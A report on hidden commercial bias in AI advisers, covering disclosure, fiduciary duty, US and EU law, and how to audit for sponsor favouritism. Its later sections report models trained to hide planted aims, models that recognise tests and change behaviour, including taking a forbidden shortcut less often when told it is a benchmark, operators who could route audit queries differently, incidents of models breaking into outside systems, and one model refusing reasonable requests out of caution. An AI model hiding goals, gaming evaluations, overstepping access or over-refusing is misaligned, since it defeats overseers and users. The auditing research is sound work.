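A specification describes the developer's intentions, but an operator such as a booking website writes its own system prompt. Operators could publish their prompts too, as xAI did with Grok's after an unauthorised change to it. Several kinds of public record are possible, but each leaves something unverified.

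| Public record | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour specification | What the developer has promised | Whether the model behaves that way |
| System prompt | Open instructions to favour someone | Whether the assistant uses this text, and what the model learned in training |
| Dated change log | When the published instructions changed | Changes the operator left out |
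| Digital fingerprint of the prompt | Whether the operator has altered the text since | Whether the assistant ever used the text |
| Proof from secure hardware | Which text the assistant used | How the text affects advice, and anything the proof does not cover |

Even a complete and genuine system prompt can mislead its readers because, as So and Imas's budget experiment suggests, it can bias advice without telling the system to favour anyone.

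Someone other than the operator should hold a copy of the change log. The log should also cover temporary tests, because companies often try a new design on a small share of users first, and a prompt that favours a sponsor for 5% of customers over one weekend may never become part of the official version.

Some operators will not want rivals to read their prompts. They could instead publish a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody can practically work out the text from it. If a regulator later asks for the prompt, the regulator can recalculate the hash to confirm that the operator has handed over the same text. The World Bank already protects its Business Ready data files this way. An operator could cheat by publishing hashes of ten prompts and later revealing the most innocent one, so it should have to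 state in advance which prompt applies to which users and when.

Proving that the assistant uses the published text takes special hardware. A protected part of the server's processor measures the software the server is running and signs the measurement with a key the operator can't copy. The user's device compares the measurement with a public list of measurements. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests from iPhones, works roughly like this, and a phone will refuse to send data to a server that fails the check. For an AI adviser, the measurement would have to cover the system prompt, the model's weights and any filters. It would still not detect bias that comes from outside, for example from a hotel search service that lists its sponsors first.

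### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is usually the cheapest remedy for a conflict of interest, because the adviser can keep the money. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* describes experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore that tested whether disclosure works. In the first, 147 students played either advisers or listeners. Advisers could examine each of six jars of coins closely, and then suggested its value. Listeners read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed the value themselves.

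Listeners always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the listener guessed accurately, but others earned more when the listener guessed too high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's private estimate | Advice | Listener's guess | Listener's average error | Listener's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $15.62 | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
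| High guesses, not disclosed | $16.79 | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $16.95 | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated their private estimates by about $3 when their conflict was hidden and by about $7 when listeners knew about it. Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the listener's guess grew by only about $2.50, an increase that could have been due to chance.

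Cain proposes two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may expect listeners to discount the advice, and so raise their figures to make up for it, much as the bank's adviser does in Liu and Sinchaisri's model. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Listeners correct too little partly because they don't know how large the bias is, and partly because a number is hard to ignore once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The figure pulled the students' answers toward it, and the warnings made no significant difference.

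In the coin experiment, people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought listeners closer to the true value. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people and four real houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose the conflict suggested $255,000.

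Sah later repeated the house experiment and again found more biased advice with disclosure. Neither study found clear evidence that disclosure changed listeners' estimates, although listeners earned less with disclosure when Sah combined the results. The evidence that disclosure leads some advisers to give more biased advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

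Disclosure can also make people feel more pressure to follow advice, even when they trust it less. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found this in six experiments, reported in *The Burden of Disclosure*. People felt the pressure because rejecting the advice meant denying the adviser a benefit. Users may feel less obliged to please a website's chatbot than a doctor sitting opposite them.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

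In the coin and house experiments, advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when they can. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled in, while listeners saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for an estimate within 10 of the true number. In one experiment, all the advisers gained from high estimates. In the next, they could choose between that arrangement and one that paid them when the listener was accurate.

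| | No choice, not disclosed | No choice, disclosed | Choice, not disclosed | Choice, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers with a conflict | 100% | 100% | 63% | 33% |
| Average exaggeration | 29 dots | 92 dots | 62 dots | 8 dots |
| Listeners within 10 dots | 27.5% | 13.0% | 14% | 35% |

Disclosure backfired when advisers could not refuse a conflict of interest, but it helped listeners when advisers could. Many refused the conflict because they preferred to have nothing embarrassing to disclose. They earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted it. Most of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

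In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict of interest when there was no disclosure, 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. Listeners in the voluntary group learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, which made silence look suspicious, but real customers often don't learn this.

A booking website can refuse commissions, so it is more like the advisers who had a choice. Some AI companies already promote their products as free of advertising, much as the advisers without a conflict were keen to say they had none. But a website that depends on commissions would lose far more than the few dollars at stake for the advisers, and a company may not feel the discomfort that led individual advisers to refuse. Disclosure seems most likely to help when customers notice it, rivals offer unconflicted advice and the operator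 can afford to give up the sponsor. If the sponsor stays, disclosure may do little good. None of these experiments tested whether disclosure changes how an AI model gives advice.

### A duty to put the user first

A *fiduciary* is someone who must by law put another person's interests ahead of their own, as a lawyer must with a client. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes applying this duty to companies whose AI agents act for consumers. It argues that disclosure alone is inadequate because a user may never see the options an agent rejected.

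They propose four obligations for developers and deployers, the companies that offer an agent to users:

- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- Don't steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
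- Get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

The duty would fall on the companies because software can't pay damages. It would cover only tasks a user has delegated and would start in fields such as healthcare and finance, where similar duties already exist. Genasci Smith and colleagues think it needs new legislation or regulation, since courts are unlikely to find that the ordinary law of agency already creates it.

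Companies could accept a duty of loyalty voluntarily, but Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, found that the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok did not include one in April 2026. The terms mostly left the risk of relying on an answer with the user. By contrast, software companies that serve law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, because the firm could otherwise lose the legal protection for its communications with clients.

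Experience in finance suggests that a duty of loyalty can change advice. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) studied US sales of variable annuities, a retirement investment that brokers sell for commission. After the Department of Labor proposed making those brokers fiduciaries, sales of high-cost annuities fell by 52%. A court struck down the rule in 2018. But a regulator can see when a broker recommends an expensive annuity, because the costs are written in its documents. Bias in an AI model's advice would be harder to prove.

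### The law in the United States and Europe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, its cases against AI companies have mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". A company that promised impartial advice and secretly favoured a sponsor would be a fairly clear target. If it had made no such promise, the FTC might have to show that the practice was unfair, which requires substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid. Small losses to many people can count as substantial harm, but the FTC would have to detect them.

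In its Endorsement Guides, the FTC also calls for disclosure of connections that might affect an endorsement's credibility. In principle, this should cover an AI agent that recommends a product for a commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether or how regulators will enforce it, particularly when the agent buys something without showing the user a recommendation.

Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, released in draft in June 2026, would create more specific duties (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). It would prohibit an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing foreseeable harm or acting against the user's reasonable expectations. The agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request. No contract or consent form could waive these duties, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate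 violation when setting fines.

Warner had formally introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, though the Stanford brief calls it a discussion draft. It then went to the Senate's commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

The June draft would leave important gaps. It covers agents that a user authorises to act on an online platform with more than 50 million US customers. The booking website's own assistant, which only recommends flights to visitors, would probably fall outside it. Private bodies could certify that an agent meets its duties, and the law would then presume compliance unless someone shows otherwise. No single agent company or platform could supply most of a certifier's revenue, but all of it could come from the companies it certifies.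 The big credit rating agencies could have passed a similar test because they had many paying issuers.

In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in brokers' and investment advisers' use of predictive data analytics. It would have required firms to evaluate these conflicts and to eliminate or neutralise those that put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's (Swan and Appelman, *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*, 2025). This would have gone further than the Schwab case, which concerned only what the company told its clients. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and would have to issue a new one to pursue such a rule (SEC, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). Investment advisers still have their older fiduciary duties.

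European law has more specific rules on paid rankings. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that shows consumers search results must clearly disclose any payment for a higher position. This rule has applied since 2022. It's less clear how it applies to a chatbot that mentions one hotel in a sentence. The Digital Markets Act prohibits the largest platforms from unfairly ranking their own products above competitors', but only if the European Commission has designated them.

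The EU's AI Act is less helpful here. It places its heaviest obligations on systems intended for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and most shopping and travel assistants fall outside those uses. It also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm. A tilt that costs one customer in ten about 12 dollars would probably not meet that standard.

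### Loyalty when the adviser is a shop

A shoe company's assistant will recommend the company's own shoes, and few customers would expect it to send them to a competitor. A strict duty to find the best product for each user would make such an assistant almost impossible to run. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore prohibit only steering that "materially" undermines the user's interests, but courts would have to decide what that means. If another brand's shoe is slightly better and ten dollars cheaper, reasonable people could disagree about whether the assistant is disloyal when it recommends its own company's shoe.

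A company's duty to its customers may depend on the role it claims. A shop's AI assistant could be free to sell only the shop's products, as long as it discloses this, doesn't hide relevant facts and recommends the shop's product that best suits the customer. A company that says its assistant compares the whole market would owe customers more. Even within the shop's own range, the assistant's recommendations could still favour products that earn a higher margin.

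Greenwood suggests writing loyalty into a contract as specific, testable behaviour, such as a promise that no seller's payment will influence a recommendation without disclosure. Greenwood gave GPT-4o mini a contract of this kind and tested it in 47 situations. Only three involved sellers' payments, and the model passed all of them, but a model that failed such situations half the time would still pass all three about one time in eight. An AI judge passed the model in 33 of the 40 consumer situations. One recurring fault was refusing reasonable requests out of caution about exceeding its authority.

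The promise also allows biased recommendations if the company discloses the bias, so it has the same weaknesses as disclosure. A stronger promise would be that the recommendation stays the same when only the payer changes.

The cost of compliance is another concern. 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* reports that the Insured Retirement Institute, an industry group, objected that the SEC's proposal would have created broad compliance burdens and discouraged innovation. Such costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If legal reviews, records and certification cost $500,000 a year, a company with 100,000 users pays $5 per user, while one with 100 million pays half a cent.

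Senator Mark Warner's office expects the AI AGENT Act to have the opposite effect. Its summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), argues that start-ups could compete on equal terms because large platforms would have to give the start-ups' agents access. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, sees truly independent agents as a possible counterweight to the platforms' power. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the duties could push agent companies away from advertising and toward subscriptions or flat fees, which would reduce some conflicts. But users who can't or won't pay might then be left with sponsor-funded assistants that the law doesn't cover.

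The June draft lets companies register at first by certifying their own compliance, which would keep the initial cost down. But it defines an agent provider to include a person who runs an agent only for themselves. Someone who set up a free, open-source agent at home to avoid sponsored advice would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use the new access to large platforms.

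## Testing an AI adviser for a hidden tilt

A promise that a recommendation won't depend on who pays means little unless someone can check it. Human advisers are hard to check because a banker who hears the same question twice, with only the fund's name changed, will notice. If an AI assistant keeps no memory between conversations, an auditor can ask it the same question thousands of times and change one detail, as Omar and colleagues did in the drug advertisement study.

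### A paired test, step by step

Suppose a hotel chain called Alder pays a booking website, and an auditor wants to know whether the payment affects the website's assistant. The auditor can only type questions, as a customer would.

1. Write a question that describes two hotels of about equal value, one Alder's and one a rival's. A lopsided choice would hide a slight tilt.
2. Write a second version in which the two hotels trade names and everything else stays the same.
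3. Put both versions to the assistant in fresh conversations, in random order and over the same days. Save each answer with its date and any version number.
4. Ask someone who can't see which version produced an answer to record which hotel it recommends, using rules fixed beforehand.
5. Take one of the two descriptions and compare how often the assistant recommends it under Alder's name and under the rival's.

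If the assistant recommends the hotel near the station 47.6% of the time when it is called Alder and 35% of the time when it has the rival's name, the Alder name raises the rate by 12.6 percentage points. This gap doesn't prove capture, because Alder may have better reviews, and models tend to favour well-known brands that have paid nothing. The auditor therefore needs to measure the same gap without the payment, for example by testing the same model without the website's instructions, or the same website before the contract began. Only the amount by which the first gap exceeds the second is evidence that the payment matters. Comparing two gaps instead of two rates doubles the number of answers needed for each version.

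If an auditor can edit a copy of the system prompt, a simpler test is to keep the question the same and change the sponsor named in the prompt.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, ran a test of this kind, though without a sponsor. Models from five providers decided whether to invest in a start-up and how much, while the founder's name and university varied and the rest of the pitch stayed fixed. The models gave 248,400 answers over 13 months. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs. Facchini does not claim that this difference is unfair.

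Facchini's handling of the 251 answers that did not follow the required format is worth copying. Facchini used a fixed rule to recover a decision from each one. Discarding them would have biased the comparison, because one model's faulty answers were concentrated among certain founders, including those with minority names.

### How many answers an auditor needs

Two rates will differ a little by luck even if the adviser is honest. For true rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed for each version is about:

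n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With the factor of 7.85, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For 35% and 47.6%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.477 / 0.0159, or about 235.

| Rate under the rival's name | Rate under the sponsor's name | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 55% | about 93 |
| 35% | 47.6% | about 235 |
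| 35% | 40% | about 1,470 |
| 35% | 37% | about 9,000 |
| 35% | 36% | about 36,000 |

Detecting a tilt half as large takes roughly four times as many answers. But at a cent per answer, the 18,000 answers needed to detect a 2-point tilt would cost only 180 dollars.

An auditor testing 50 sponsors should use a stricter standard than the 5% significance level, at which two or three would look suspicious by luck alone. Requiring significance at the 0.1% level avoids most of these false alarms but raises the number of answers needed from 235 to about 510.

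All these figures are valid only if each answer is an independent trial, which is often untrue. A model may answer the same question the same way every time, so an auditor who asks one question 235 times learns mainly about that question. Answers to related questions may also be linked, as when the answers to 50 questions about hotels in Paris all depend on the model's training data about one chain there. The drug advertisement study's 258,559 responses came from only 33 patient cases.

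Treating the question as the unit is safer. The auditor works out how many points the sponsor's name added to each question and averages these changes. If they vary between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 33 questions has a standard error of 25/√33, or about 4.4 points. The auditor could then reliably detect a tilt of about 12 points, but repeating the same 33 questions would not reveal a tilt of 2 points. Detecting a 2-point tilt would take (2.8 × 25 / 2)² = 1,225 different questions.

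Facchini made the same adjustment, calculating uncertainty by founder's name because each run had 5,400 answers but only 36 names. Each ethnic origin had three names per gender, so the comparisons between origins are weaker than they appear from the number of answers.

### What a test from outside misses

A company can limit a tilt to certain customers. If a booking website uses its sponsor-friendly prompt for 5% of accounts, an auditor with one account will probably never see it. With sixty accounts, the auditor would have a 95% chance of including at least one affected account, but would have to examine each account separately. Pooling the answers from all customers would shrink a 12.6-point tilt to 0.63 points, which would take about 90,000 answers per version to detect. A tilt that appears only at weekends, or only in questions about one city, is equally easy to miss.

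The adviser may also change after the test. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and returned a year later. Their providers had retired two, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. The fourth, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but given the same prompts, it favoured elite universities only about four fifths as strongly as before. In another case, Google began sending requests for one model to its successor 24 days after Facchini had tested the original. Providers' stated notice periods for such changes ranged from zero to six months.

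Outsiders usually can't tell when a company changes an AI adviser after it has been tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Most published detailed safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that customers were still getting the model that was tested. A company can also change the system prompt, filters or search sources without changing the model's version number. Six of the nine had terms of service that restricted testing or might discourage it.

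Testing a recommendation for a tilt also requires a guess about whom it favours. Swapping Alder's name, for example, will not reveal that the website favours an airline. Researchers have studied the harder problem of finding a tilt without such a guess by training models to have a secret aim and asking others to find it.

### Audits of models with planted aims

In an early contest of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) had some researchers train models with hidden objectives while other teams, with different levels of access, tried to discover those objectives. According to Lamerton and Roger, tools that separate a model's internal activity into interpretable parts could recover the objectives. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

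Such tools looked less effective in a much larger test. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as promoting itself or secretly favouring a country, and trained them not to disclose the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model, made ten guesses about what was wrong with it and passed if any guess was right.

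| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation plus many varied openings that the model had to continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Conversation plus many texts that the model had to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The best methods did not need the model's internals, and tools that did use them helped only with some models. This was partly because the agent sometimes ignored a useful tool, or saw good evidence and failed to draw the right conclusion. A skilled human team might get more from the same access. Even the successful methods need more than a chat window, since an ordinary customer usually can't make an assistant continue raw text.

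The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time with models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. A company that wanted an assistant to favour its products would probably use example conversations, so the lower success rates seem the better guide to that case.

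Other features of the test made it easier than a real audit. Every model had a behaviour to find, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model that had none. An auditor would not persuade a regulator by reporting ten suspicions, at most one of them correct. The models were also playing a fictional assistant from an invented company, and some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers.

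Lamerton and Roger planted a narrower tilt. Their models were loyal to one politician but showed it only to users with certain extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors questioned the models in five ways and found nothing, even when they knew which kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once they knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any technique on any model was 17%.

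A paired test did better when the auditors knew the favoured politician's name and the trigger. They observed the loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts with that politician and in 4 to 8% with four others. The test would still need an untrained model for comparison, because in a separate automated audit the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time despite having no loyalty.

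Commercial auditors have an advantage because a sponsor usually leaves evidence, such as a contract or a payment. If operators had to disclose their sponsors to the auditor, the auditor could test the adviser for a tilt toward each named sponsor. Access to training data would also help. Lamerton and Roger found that another AI model could pick out the planted conversations in samples of the training data, though less precisely when those conversations made up only about 3% of the data.

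### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that an adviser behaves the same way during an audit as it does with customers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that this assumption is getting weaker. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

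In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the company's Mythos Preview model considered the possibility that it was being tested, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

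A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave normally. Anthropic's measure is closer to what an auditor needs because it counts the transcripts in which an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

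A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut 34% of the time. When one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the findings very tentative, and they come from one task.

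Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

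None of these experiments concerned sponsors, but they suggest that an auditor should hide the purpose of a question more carefully than the fact that it is a test. A question about commissions reveals what the auditor is looking for, while a plain request to choose between two hotels reveals little. If a model inferred the purpose, it might stop favouring the sponsor in both versions, and the paired test would find no difference.

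The operator can recognise an audit even if the model can't, because thousands of nearly identical questions from one account are easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest company could detect specially constructed questions and send them to the model it claims to offer, while giving ordinary customers a cheaper one.

An operator may be able to hide a tilt by changing very few answers. In the hotel test, with 235 answers per version, changing about ten would be enough to make a 12.6-point tilt statistically insignificant. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows more generally that the number of answers a company must change depends on how much bias it wants to hide and on the size of the smallest group in the test. The paper proposes a protocol that keeps the company from fitting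 its changes to the auditor's questions.

### Volkswagen and the case for sampling real use

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that ran the emissions controls fully only during official tests. These tests measured exhaust in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The software detected a test from clues such as the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers.

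In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagens and a BMW and drove them on ordinary roads. The council, a research group, had expected American diesels to be clean. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, but admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its new models.

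Repeating the laboratory test ten thousand times would have given a precise but wrong result. The road test worked because the car was in ordinary use, which is also a reason to audit an AI adviser using a random sample of its real conversations.

To test whether a sponsor's name changes an assistant's advice, an auditor can copy a random sample of customers' questions and make a second version of each in which only that name is different. The auditor then sends both versions through the live service, mixed in with ordinary traffic. The auditor can also compare the answers to the unaltered copies with the recorded answers that customers received. If the assistant favoured the sponsor more often in its answers to customers, the operator or the model may be treating the auditor's copies differently. A change in the model between the two dates could also cause this difference, so the auditor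 should send the copies soon after customers ask the original questions.

The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Software engineers deliberately programmed the car to detect tests, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. Anyone could also buy a Volkswagen and drive it with instruments on board without asking the company, but an auditor needs the operator's help to get a random sample of an assistant's conversations. Volunteers could donate their own conversations, but they would not be typical customers.

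### What auditors need to see

Companies still decide how much help to give. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had skipped testing there.

A more open arrangement began in December 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how the non-profit research lab's staff will spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing its alignment tests. They can use several models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' unedited reasoning and many past transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what the staff could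 not examine. The pilot does not cover commercial bias or what other companies build with OpenAI's models.

Auditors also need complete logs. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Nobody could have run these searches if the transcripts had not been stored, and the company might not have discovered the gap without the outside review.

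Each log entry should include the exact version of the model and the system prompt that produced the answer. Facchini did not save the name of the model that responded in the first round of tests, and by the following year OpenAI's usage records no longer went back that far. The study's code was then the only evidence of which OpenAI model had responded. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and auditing again whenever the model changes, instead of once a year.

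Some evidence can come only from people. A test can show that an assistant favours Alder, but an employee may know that a manager asked for the tilt, or that the company turns it off for auditors. A tip can also make a test possible. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest this, because their auditors found the hidden loyalty only after they knew whom it served.

Employees will rarely come forward if they would lose their jobs for it, as the *Doing Business* case showed. Some staff there were on short-term contracts, so whistleblower protection has to cover contractors as well as permanent staff. It should also let them show a regulator a system prompt or a sponsor's contract even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

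### Privacy and trade secrets

People tell AI assistants about their illnesses, debts and politics, and they did not agree to let an auditor read those conversations. Removing names doesn't always help, since someone who mentions a rare disease and a small town may still be identifiable. Auditors could reduce the risk by running the paired test inside the operator's systems and taking away only the totals. They also need just a tiny sample of the conversations on a service with millions of users, since by the earlier calculation 1,225 different questions are enough to detect a 2-point tilt.

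Deleting conversation logs quickly protects users, but it also destroys the evidence of a tilt. An operator could keep a small random sample for a year and delete the rest, as long as someone else chose the sample. Otherwise, the operator could leave out the conversations that most favored the sponsor.

Companies also object that system prompts and contracts are trade secrets. This is partly reasonable, because a rival could copy a prompt that took months to write. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. Transluce may say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions, and the full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an audit of commercial bias, someone more independent of the company, such as a regulator, would need to read the full version, since the company might want to remove the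 sponsor's identity and commission. The public version could still give the rates with and without the sponsor's name, which would tell a competitor little about how the assistant works.

Auditors also need some secrecy, because an operator who sees the questions beforehand can prepare for them. But nobody can check the audit if the questions are never published. Auditors could publish the method and a hash of the questions before the test, and the questions themselves afterwards.
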